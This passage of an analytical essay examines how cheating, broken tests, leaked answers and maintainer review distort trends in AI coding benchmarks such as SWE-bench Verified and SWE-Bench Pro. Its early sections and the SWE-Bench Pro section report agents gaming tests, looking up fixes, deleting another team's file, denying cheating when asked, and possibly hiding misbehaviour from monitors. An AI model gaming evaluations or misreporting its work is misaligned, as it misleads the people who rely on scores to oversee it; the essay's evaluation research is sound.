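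The results for the two 2026 models show that the treatment of cheated runs now affects the trend more than it did when the best models were in the middle of the suite's range. An evaluator could separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the ceiling by reporting the share of cheated runs for each band of task lengths. If that share rose within a band while the prompts and detection method stayed the same, that would be good evidence that agents were cheating more.

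### Cheating rates by model and release date

If newer models cheat more and auditors miss some of it, the overstatement factor grows with release date and progress looks faster than it is. The most recent comparison of many models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

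Cheating rates didn't simply rise with release date. Gray Swan lists four models under dates between 12 and 18 November 2026, and their rates differed by up to a factor of 23. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate in the results was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the developer matters more than the date.

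OpenAI's models may be cheating less. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest level of detected cheating METR had recorded, and five months later the company's new models were at the bottom of Gray Swan's range. The two tests use different tasks, prompts and definitions, so they can't show that cheating fell, but they make it hard to argue that each new generation cheats more than the last.

When a trend line includes only record-setting models, its points come from different developers at different times. If the lead passes from a developer whose agents rarely cheat to one whose agents often do, the overstatement of capability can grow even though neither developer's cheating rate has changed. Only the cheating rates of models on the line affect its slope, so a model that never held the record has no effect, however often it cheats.

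A reviser also can't use Gray Swan's percentages to correct another benchmark, because Gray Swan counts a wider range of misbehaviour than false passes. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't necessarily inflate a capability score. The effect of cheating on a time horizon also depends on which tasks the agent cheated on. Ten cheated passes in a thousand runs are only 1% of the runs, but they could move the horizon considerably if they were all on the few longest tasks.

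Headlines about how many models cheat are even less useful. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. But a model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. With enough runs, almost every model will cheat at least once, whether its cheating rate is rising or falling.

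### Exploitable benchmarks and undetected cheating

Some audits look for weaknesses in a benchmark without examining the scores that models obtained on it. BenchJack, one such audit, found that nine of the ten benchmarks it examined could be exploited. An exploit inflates a score only if an agent used it and the evaluator counted the result as a pass, so the published scores on those nine benchmarks may still be correct.

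The cybersecurity audit shows how different the two quantities can be. Every task was open to all 22 models, and without a warning all but one of them cheated, but Kouremetis still classed 62.9% of passes as honest. The average pass rate was 41.5%. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers it to 26.1%, while removing those runs from the total would give 30.9%. Cheating had inflated some models' scores by as much as fivefold and one model's score not at all. No single correction would have worked for every model, so a reviser has to read each model's runs.

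Auditors who read the runs can catch only the cheating they recognise. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% of passes that involved cheating with much lower figures from earlier audits. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study, Meerkat, had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The figures aren't fully comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs, including failures, and different models and prompts can produce different rates. Still, the tenfold difference between the two shares of successful runs is large enough that the earlier auditors may have missed a lot of cheating.

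Missed cheating can leave a corrected score far too high. Suppose auditors had examined the runs in Kouremetis's study and caught cheating in only 3.4% of passes. They would have lowered the average score from 41.5% to 40.1% and published that as the corrected score, although the honest score was 26.1%. If a review catches a share r of cheated passes, it misses (1 − r)/r for each one it finds. That ratio is 1/9 at r = 0.9 and 9 at r = 0.1.

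An evaluator can estimate what share of cheated runs a review catches in several ways. One is to plant known examples of cheating among the runs and count how many the review finds, though planted examples may be easier to spot than cheating an agent devised itself. Another is to compare two independent searches. If a language model finds 40 cheated runs and a keyword search finds 30, including 24 of the language model's 40, this suggests that the keyword search catches 60% of all cheated runs. Its 30 finds then imply a total of about 50. Together the searches found 46 different runs, which leaves about four undetected. This is probably an underestimate, because both methods are likely to miss the same subtle cases.

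The most direct check is to read a random sample of passes that nobody flagged. If careful readers find no cheating in 60 of them, the true share among unflagged passes is probably below 5%, since a higher share would have produced at least one case 95% of the time. The sample should come mainly from long tasks, where a few missed cases have the greatest effect on the horizon. Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable, because most of the models that the UK institute caught cheating would not admit it.

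Changes in detection over time may also distort the trend. METR (2026) studied how well one model could spot another pursuing a hidden second task, and compared results across agents and monitors of different strengths. If agents improve faster than monitors, a growing share of cheating will go unnoticed, and newer horizons will be more inflated than older ones. Improved monitors can bias the trend in the opposite direction if an evaluator uses them on new models but leaves old scores alone, because the evaluator will record more cheating among the new models even if their behaviour is no different. Running the new monitor over the old transcripts, where they survive, avoids this.

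A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

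## Correcting broken, weak and leaked tasks in software-engineering benchmarks

An agent can also get the wrong score without cheating. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python issues behind the percentage line, uses hidden tests that project developers wrote to check their own fixes. So some tests are too strict and others too weak. The fixes are also public, so models may have trained on them.

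According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and the leading agents had passed 70% by mid-2025. Progress then seemed to slow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a gain of only six points over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. It also reports an audit of tasks that models often failed.

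### The tasks o3 kept failing

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks (27.6%) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem the engineers reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only one particular implementation could pass. One test file, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One such task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in sympy, a mathematics library. The tests check all three fixes, but the description mentions only one of the bugs.

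The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The audit isn't enough to correct every model's score. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, a good way to find tests that reject correct work but a poor way to find ones that accept wrong work. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so most of them are probably among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. The share of flawed tasks among those 362 is unknown, and there is no reason to expect it to match the 59.4% found in the audited tasks. A corrected score also depends on how many of the 82 tasks found to be flawed each model passed, which varies by model.

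### How much of the slowdown was real

The simplest correction assumes that no model passed any of the 82 flawed tasks and that the other 418 are valid. A score of 74.9% is 374.5 passes out of 500, or 89.6% of the 418 valid tasks. A score of 80.9% likewise becomes 96.8%. The gain between the two scores, measured in log-odds, which have no upper limit, grows from 0.35 to about 1.25.

Anyone testing whether progress slowed has to correct the earlier scores too. Staley's LessWrong comment put the best score in April 2025 at about 64%, four months before it reached 74.9%.

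| Period | Reported scores | Monthly gain in log-odds | Scores on 418 valid tasks | Monthly gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August 2025 | 64% to 74.9% | 0.13 | 76.6% to 89.6% | 0.24 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 74.9% to 80.9% | 0.06 | 89.6% to 96.8% | 0.21 |

The reported growth rate fell by more than half from the first period to the second, but the corrected rate fell by only about a seventh. On this assumption, broken tasks explain most of the apparent slowdown, because they capped scores at 83.6% and the leading model was already close to that limit.

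The corrected gain is sensitive to small changes in which tasks are counted. At 96.8%, the later model fails only 13 or 14 valid tasks, so if the audit missed five flawed tasks among them, the gain rises from 1.25 to 1.59. The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. The 74.9% is GPT-5's score, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's evaluation used 477 tasks, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Counting the missing 23 as failures lowers GPT-5's score to 71.5% and raises the corrected gain to 1.63.

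A bigger problem is the assumption that no model passed a flawed task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible, and these were presumably among the 82. The table shows how much the answer depends on which models could solve flawed tasks.

| Flawed tasks passed by the earlier model | Flawed tasks passed by the later model | Scores on valid tasks | Gain in log-odds |
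|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% to 96.8% | 1.25 |
| 31 | 31 | 82.2% to 89.4% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 31 | 89.6% to 89.4% | −0.03 |

In the last row, the later model scored six points higher than the earlier one, and the whole gain came from flawed tasks. OpenAI did not report how many flawed tasks the two record-setting models passed, so their scores are consistent with either rapid progress or no progress.

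### Leaked answers

GPT-5.2 solved one task whose tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, added this parameter around version 4.1. Remembering the original code helps most when the tests require details that nobody could work out from the description. An auditor therefore can't correct for contamination and for broken tests separately.

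OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so once when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the material, but a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it anyway. Some apparent recall may also be good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere.

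Contamination raises scores, so correcting for it lowers the trend line, but the correction could make the slope steeper or flatter. Newer models may have seen more copies of the answers, in which case correcting for contamination would lower their scores more and flatten the slope. However, stronger models need the leaked answers less often, which would have the opposite effect.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison over time, examining 123 submissions to the Verified leaderboard. They tested whether a model could complete rare snippets of a project's code, which suggests that it had trained on the project. They then checked whether the developers' fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. When they left out the tasks that met both conditions, scores fell by 42.5% of their original value for 2023 models and by 5.2% for 2025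 models.

If that is right, contamination inflated the old scores more than the new ones, and correcting for it makes progress look faster. SWE-agent, an early coding agent, scored 22.4% with GPT-4, and a 42.5% cut reduces this to 12.9%. The leading agent in the study falls from 78.8% to 74.7%. The gap between the two, measured in log-odds, grows by about 17%, from 2.56 to 2.99.

Some of these drops reflect task difficulty rather than memory. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues classed as clean for the leading agent. Reweighting that agent's clean results to match the full benchmark's mix of task lengths gives 77.6%, which leaves 1.2 points of its 4.1-point drop. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole change over time, because the drop on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour also shrank, from 55.8% to nearly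 zero. However, the clean tasks may be unusual in other ways, because developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of them.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the same tasks and disguising them. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did, and paraphrased the descriptions. GPT 5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. GPT 5.1's fall is 0.35 in log-odds, as large as the reported six-month gain in the best score.

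To check that the disguise didn't itself make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, although 19 passes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The fall on older tasks reflects more than leaked answers, because knowing how Django is laid out also helps with real work on Django. All four models in the study are recent, so the results can't show whether the advantage has grown.

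To find the net effect on the trend, a reviser would need old and new models' results on the original and disguised versions of the same tasks, with flawed tasks counted separately. On valid tasks, the gap between a model's results on the two versions would estimate its advantage from familiarity, and the change in that gap from old to new models would give the effect on the slope. For example, if the gap were 0.2 in log-odds for the model at 74.9% and 0.6 for the one at 80.9%, the corrected gain of 1.25 would shrink to 0.85.

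Testing on fresh tasks is easier, but a lower score on them could reflect less contamination or harder tasks. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), one agent scored 43.2% on Verified and 19.25% on recent issues, which may also have been harder. *SWE-Bench Pro*, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified, includes both public and private tasks. The private tasks are less likely to have leaked, but they come from different projects.

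### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation of it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

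The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best score exceeds that, so the simplest correction for Verified does not work here. A score of 80.3% is 587 passes. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 valid ones, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. With the higher count, at least 105 were.

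Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests don't catch incomplete fixes. OpenAI's two reviews put these at 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 30 and 69 tasks. At least 26 or 36 passes must therefore have been on tasks with overly strict tests or poor instructions. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and others may come from leaked answers. Agents can also look up answers during the run. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that restricting access to the web and project history lowered Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 14.1 points, but Opus 4.6's by less than one.

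In May 2026 Datacurve, a company launching a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro's tests and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat, which gives the figures as 8.5% and 24%, reports that Datacurve took 30 tasks at random, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the fixes worked. Although this produced 900 runs, a few bad tasks among the 30 could account for much of the error.

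If Datacurve's figures are the shares of wrong fixes accepted and correct fixes rejected, they imply a simple relation:

reported pass rate = 0.08 + 0.67 × true pass rate

The reported score then rises by only two-thirds as much as the true one. A reported rise from 40% to 60% would correspond to a true rise from 48% to 78%, so the corrected line would be about 50% steeper. But a perfect model would score only 75% under this formula, and the best reported score is 80.3%. Either the 30 tasks were unrepresentative or the error rates are different for the leading model. A reviser therefore can't apply Datacurve's averages to the whole line.

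### What earlier corrections changed

Researchers had been rescoring SWE-bench for well over a year before OpenAI's first audit. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared 251 passing fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4 against the developers' fixes. For about a third of the passes, the issue's description or comments contained the solution. Nearly another third were wrong or incomplete fixes that weak tests had accepted. Removing both kinds cut the agent's score on the original 2,294-task SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97%. The same kind of review cut its score on Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%. The scores fell sharply, but the study covered only one agent, so there was no ranking or rate of progress to correct.

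Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rescored 45 agents on Verified in *UTBoost*. They had a language model write additional tests, ran these on both the agents' and the developers' fixes, and reviewed any differences by hand. They also repaired the program that reads test results, which had misrecorded some tests in 54% of the tasks. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 rankings, but the top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%, and SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 21.8%. The gap between those two scores shrank from 1.44 to 1.42 in log-odds, so the rate of progress barely changed.

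The same agent lost 12.4 points in one audit and 0.6 in the other. Most of the difference comes from the 37 passes that Aleithan and colleagues rejected because the issue contained the solution. Counting those as failures assumes that the agent could not have fixed any of the bugs without the hint. METR makes the same assumption when it counts cheated runs as failures. Aleithan and colleagues also rejected 25 fixes as incorrect or incomplete, while Yu and colleagues' corrections removed only three passes. Human readers evidently notice faults that generated tests miss, and a project's maintainers may be stricter still.

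*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthened tests that rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents, or nearly 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Because the rescoring covered only the top 30, it provides little evidence about the long-run rate.

### Dropping or repairing bad tasks

Dropping bad tasks is the easiest way to correct a trend line if the reviser has every model's result on every task. The SWE-bench leaderboard keeps logs for many submissions, but a developer may announce only a total score. If auditors check only the tasks that o3 fails, they will remove more of o3's failures than other models', and the correction will raise o3's score the most.

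Leaked tasks are harder to drop because each model has seen a different set. In Wu and colleagues' study, most of the top ten agents had 174 clean tasks, but the two that used GPT-5 had 149. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened several SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. Such a score may measure that model more fairly, but it isn't comparable with an older model's score on all 500 tasks. A trend line needs one set of tasks that is clean for every model on it, which may be small.

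Repairing the tests keeps more of the benchmark than removing the broken tasks. If the agents' original fixes were saved, the reviser can regrade them without running any model again, as Yu and colleagues did. If the repair changes the task description, the models have to attempt the task again, and some of the older ones may no longer be available. Neither kind of repair corrects for answers a model has already memorized.

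Rerunning models on a corrected benchmark can change some scores much more than others. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes how Datacurve removed unreliable tests and began grading each fix in a clean environment. For the ten configurations run on both versions, score changes ranged from −3.8 to +9.1 points and averaged +0.9. Some of this variation is chance, since the error margins on the new scores run from 1 to 6 points. Even so, adding the average change to the old scores would have been a poor substitute for rerunning the models.

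The agent software has to stay the same too. When Epoch AI upgraded its software for Verified in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch re-evaluated key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version. Adding the new scores to the old chart would have made the software upgrade look like sudden progress in the models.

### Joining an old benchmark to a new one

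Once the best models pass nearly all the valid tasks, the reviser has to continue the trend line with a harder benchmark, using models scored on both benchmarks to connect them. The simplest method is to subtract each of these models' log-odds on the new benchmark from its log-odds on the old one, average the differences, and add that average to the log-odds of every later score. This works only if a given improvement in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on both benchmarks.

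Suppose that four models appear six months apart and improve at a constant rate.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | 88% | 62% |
| D | not tested | 88% |

On the old benchmark, the log-odds rise by 1 from A to B and again from B to C. On the new benchmark they rise by 1.5 at each step, perhaps because its tasks are closer together in difficulty. If the reviser joins the two benchmarks at C by adding a constant, D is placed 1.5 above C, and progress falsely appears to speed up by half where the benchmark changed. Comparing B and C on both benchmarks shows the difference in scale, and dividing the new gains by 1.5 correctly places D 1 above C.

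Two shared models give only a rough estimate of that ratio. If the old benchmark had 500 tasks and the new one had 113, as DeepSWE does, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone would be about a quarter of the ratio. The reviser needs more shared models, with a wide range of abilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* dataset has task-by-task results for 68 configurations, which could be used for this comparison if the same configurations also had results on the old benchmark.

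Leaked answers can also distort the join between the old and new benchmarks. DeepSWE's tasks are less exposed because, as Epoch AI notes, its makers wrote them from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. But if the models scored on both benchmarks had seen the old one's answers, their old scores are too high relative to their new ones. The join then adds the same inflation to every later model's score, including those of models tested only on clean tasks.

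Switching from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro would bend the trend line sharply upward. The best score's log-odds grew by 0.06 a month on Verified in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and by 0.32 a month on SWE-Bench Pro over the eight months OpenAI reports. Some of the difference may come from Verified's broken tasks, since the simplest correction for them raises its growth to 0.21 a month. Some of the growth on SWE-Bench Pro probably comes from agents looking up fixes.

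## Changing the standard from passing tests to acceptable work

A benchmark with no broken tests or leaked answers would still measure only whether code passes its tests, and the maintainers of a software project may reject code that passes every test. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. They check that the change works, but they also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated files alone.

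### Wrong scores and different standards

If a patch passes the tests for a SWE-bench Verified issue but leaves the bug in place or breaks something else, the score is wrong and a reviser should correct it. A maintainer might also reject a patch that fixes the bug with clumsy code, but that pass is still correct because the score measures whether the patch works, not whether the code is good enough to merge.

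*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark task that requires a single function to print all of a program's warnings to the error channel. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error channel. The program prints exactly the same text either way, so a grader that checked only the output would correctly pass the patch. But the maintainer who wrote the task treats the split as a reason to refuse the patch, because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changes the function.

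Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 patches pass the tests, but maintainers would reject 35 of those. Ten don't fix the issue, five break other code, and 20 are badly written. Removing the first two groups gives a corrected benchmark score of 55%, and removing the badly written patches as well leaves 35% that maintainers would merge. Forecasts of when agents will be able to fix most bugs need the 55% figure, while forecasts of when they will deliver finished work need the 35%. Calling 35% the corrected score would make the benchmark's error look like 35 percentage points instead of 15.

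METR first compared the two standards in a small study, its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one failed to do its main job, so only that one was a false pass by the benchmark's own standard.

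METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish each of those four patches, a third of the average time the original work took. A patch that isn't ready to merge can therefore still save a developer a lot of time. METR's David Rein cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Even if maintainers would merge half of all passing patches, they would reject all the patches in a sample of four one time in 16.

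### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a much larger comparison, which made it possible to fit trend lines to the same patches under both standards. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated grader, and the 31 that had failed served as a check. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025.

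The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, since the projects' usual checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard more lenient than in the August comparison.

Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

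After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply an average grader score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline includes only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch the grader had failed. Its check found a wrongly rejected patch for one of 27 issues, so the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audits had already found overly strict tests. But even if maintainers would accept 19% of the failed patches,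 a gap of about 12 points would remain, so the level result is solid.

### How much slower the merge rate rises

The merge rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. METR calls this only suggestive, and the result changes easily in its own checks.

| Data used | Gap in level, points (standard error) | Gap in slope, points a year (standard error) |
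|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is large in every row. The slope gap more than halves when METR leaves out GPT-5, the one model that wasn't state of the art on the benchmark at release. METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and because it came out near the end of the period, it pulls down the later part of the merge line. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than the grader's scores, which reverses the sign of the slope gap. The differences between scikit-learn and the other two projects are larger than chance would usually produce,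 but each project had only one or two reviewers, so they may reflect the reviewers as much as the code.

Dividing merge rates by 0.68 makes their trend line steeper, which reduces the slope gap from 15.5 to 9.6. Without this adjustment, merge rates would rise more slowly than the grader's scores even if agents improved equally on both standards, because even perfect patches might be merged only about 68% of the time.

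METR's results imply that the grader's score rose by about 28 percentage points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, here 58%, the merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year. If anything, then, maintainers accepted a slightly larger share of passing patches over time, so the merge rate's slower rise in points doesn't mean that those patches were getting worse. On a log-odds scale, the fitted merge line still rises about a quarter more slowly than the grader's.

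The gap between the two lines can also be read as a delay. The fitted merge rate for September 2025, about 42%, matches the grader's fitted score from about a year earlier. METR had raised this possibility in August 2025, suggesting that agents might lag behind on the qualities that tests can't check but be improving on them at a similar pace.

The data from these five models aren't enough to determine which description is right, because four of the models were released within seven months of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released eight months before the next model and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance in release dates, so the slope depends heavily on it. Ten models released evenly over three years, with the same number of patches each, would cut the slope's standard error by about two-thirds.

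### The same patches as time horizons

METR also turned both sets of results into 50% time horizons, using the estimates of human working time that come with SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Horizon by grader | Horizon by maintainers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
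| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 |

METR considers the difference in level its most robust finding, but does not mention adjusting for the human baseline in its description of this analysis. If it did not adjust, part of the sevenfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from reviewers who would also have rejected many human patches.

The ratio measures overstatement only for a reader who took the grader's horizon as a measure of mergeable work. It doesn't grow steadily with release date, so the doubling time depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. In lines fitted to the table's rounded horizons, the horizon doubles about every four months by the grader's standard and every 14 months by the maintainers'. Leaving out GPT-5 shortens the maintainers' doubling time to about eight months. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead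 lengthens the grader's doubling time to 11 months, and the maintainers' horizons then show no growth.

METR puts the difference in doubling times at −9.8 months, with a 95% interval from −158 to 2. The grader's doubling time could be 13 years shorter than the maintainers', or two months longer. The interval is lopsided because a doubling time is one divided by a slope. As the slope approaches zero, the doubling time goes to infinity, so a small uncertainty about a nearly flat line becomes a large one in months. Doublings per year are a better unit for this comparison, and in that unit the grader's line rises by 2.8 and the maintainers' by 0.9.

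The task lengths cause a separate problem. SWE-bench Verified gives them only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR uses one value for each range. Most of the issues are short. If maintainers accept fewer than half of a model's patches even on the shortest tasks, the model's 50% horizon is shorter than any task in the data, and the estimate depends on how steep the fitted curve is.

An agent's fitted horizon can fall even when the agent improves. In an invented example, maintainers accept 40% of an agent's patches for eight-minute tasks and 25% for 30-minute tasks, which gives a fitted horizon of 3.7 minutes. If the agent improves and they accept 35% for the 30-minute tasks, the curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a shorter task length, so the horizon falls to 39 seconds. METR's main task suite has enough very short tasks to avoid this problem, but SWE-bench Verified doesn't,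 so percentage scores are the safer basis for a trend in these data.

### Whether merge rates stopped rising

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's merge rates. It found a possible step up towards the end of 2024 and no improvement after that. It tested this with leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits a line to the other four, predicts the missing merge rate and records the squared error. The method repeats this for each model and averages the errors, and a lower average means better predictions.

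A gentle upward slope scored 0.0129, a step followed by a flat line scored 0.0117, and a constant merge rate over the whole period scored 0.0100. The post concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The square roots of the scores give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best and worst descriptions differ by only 1.4 points. The best description also has no step, so taking the ranking literally means concluding that nothing improved after June 2024 either, which contradicts the step that the post began with.

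Cross-validation can't test the step properly on these data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from before the end of 2024, so holding it out leaves no data on the earlier, lower merge rate. Holding it out is also a problem for the sloping line, which must then be extrapolated eight months back from four models released within seven months.

Given the models' release dates, the test strongly favours a constant. If merge rates rise in a straight line, with individual models scattered around it, the line does better than the constant on average only when the yearly rise is more than about 1.9 times the typical scatter. The limited number of patches alone scatters the adjusted merge rates by six or seven points, and real differences between models add to that. With a scatter of ten points, the constant would still be expected to do better even if merge rates were rising by 18 points a year,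 about what METR's fit implies. The result would be expected if there were no progress, but it could easily occur with fast progress too.

The choice of models adds to the scatter. Three of the five are Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, one is the larger Opus, and one comes from another company. A line through one developer's flagship models would be smoother, but it would still be short.

METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows improvements that the merge rate only partly reflects. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. It again found that scores were about half the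 grader's and rose about ten points a year more slowly, though they still rose by about 18 points a year.

Entropic Thoughts has a point about the burden of proof. Many people were sure throughout 2025 that agents were getting much better at real programming, but METR's merge rates only weakly support that belief. The post's postscript acknowledges that newer models may have brought another step up, but adds that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

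### Evidence from newer models

Some of the later evidence points to real improvement. METR reported in February 2026 that recent models appeared to speed up experienced open-source developers, whereas the models of early 2025 had slowed them down. The trial had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) reports that AI-written fixes to the project went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year. This is one maintainer's experience with one project, and the people submitting the patches may have become more skilled too.

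*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares the quality of passing patches from an older and a newer model from each of two developers, using the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks, up from 108 for Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133, up from 79 for DeepSeek R1. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, automated checks of code quality found no clear improvement in the newer model's patches.

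That would fit a merge rate that rises in proportion to the number of passes, but the study had little power to detect any other pattern. One of the two checking tools gave identical results for 66 of the 71 tasks that both Claude models solved. Even if the other five had all favoured the same model, the difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model solved, which are the ones that raised its score.

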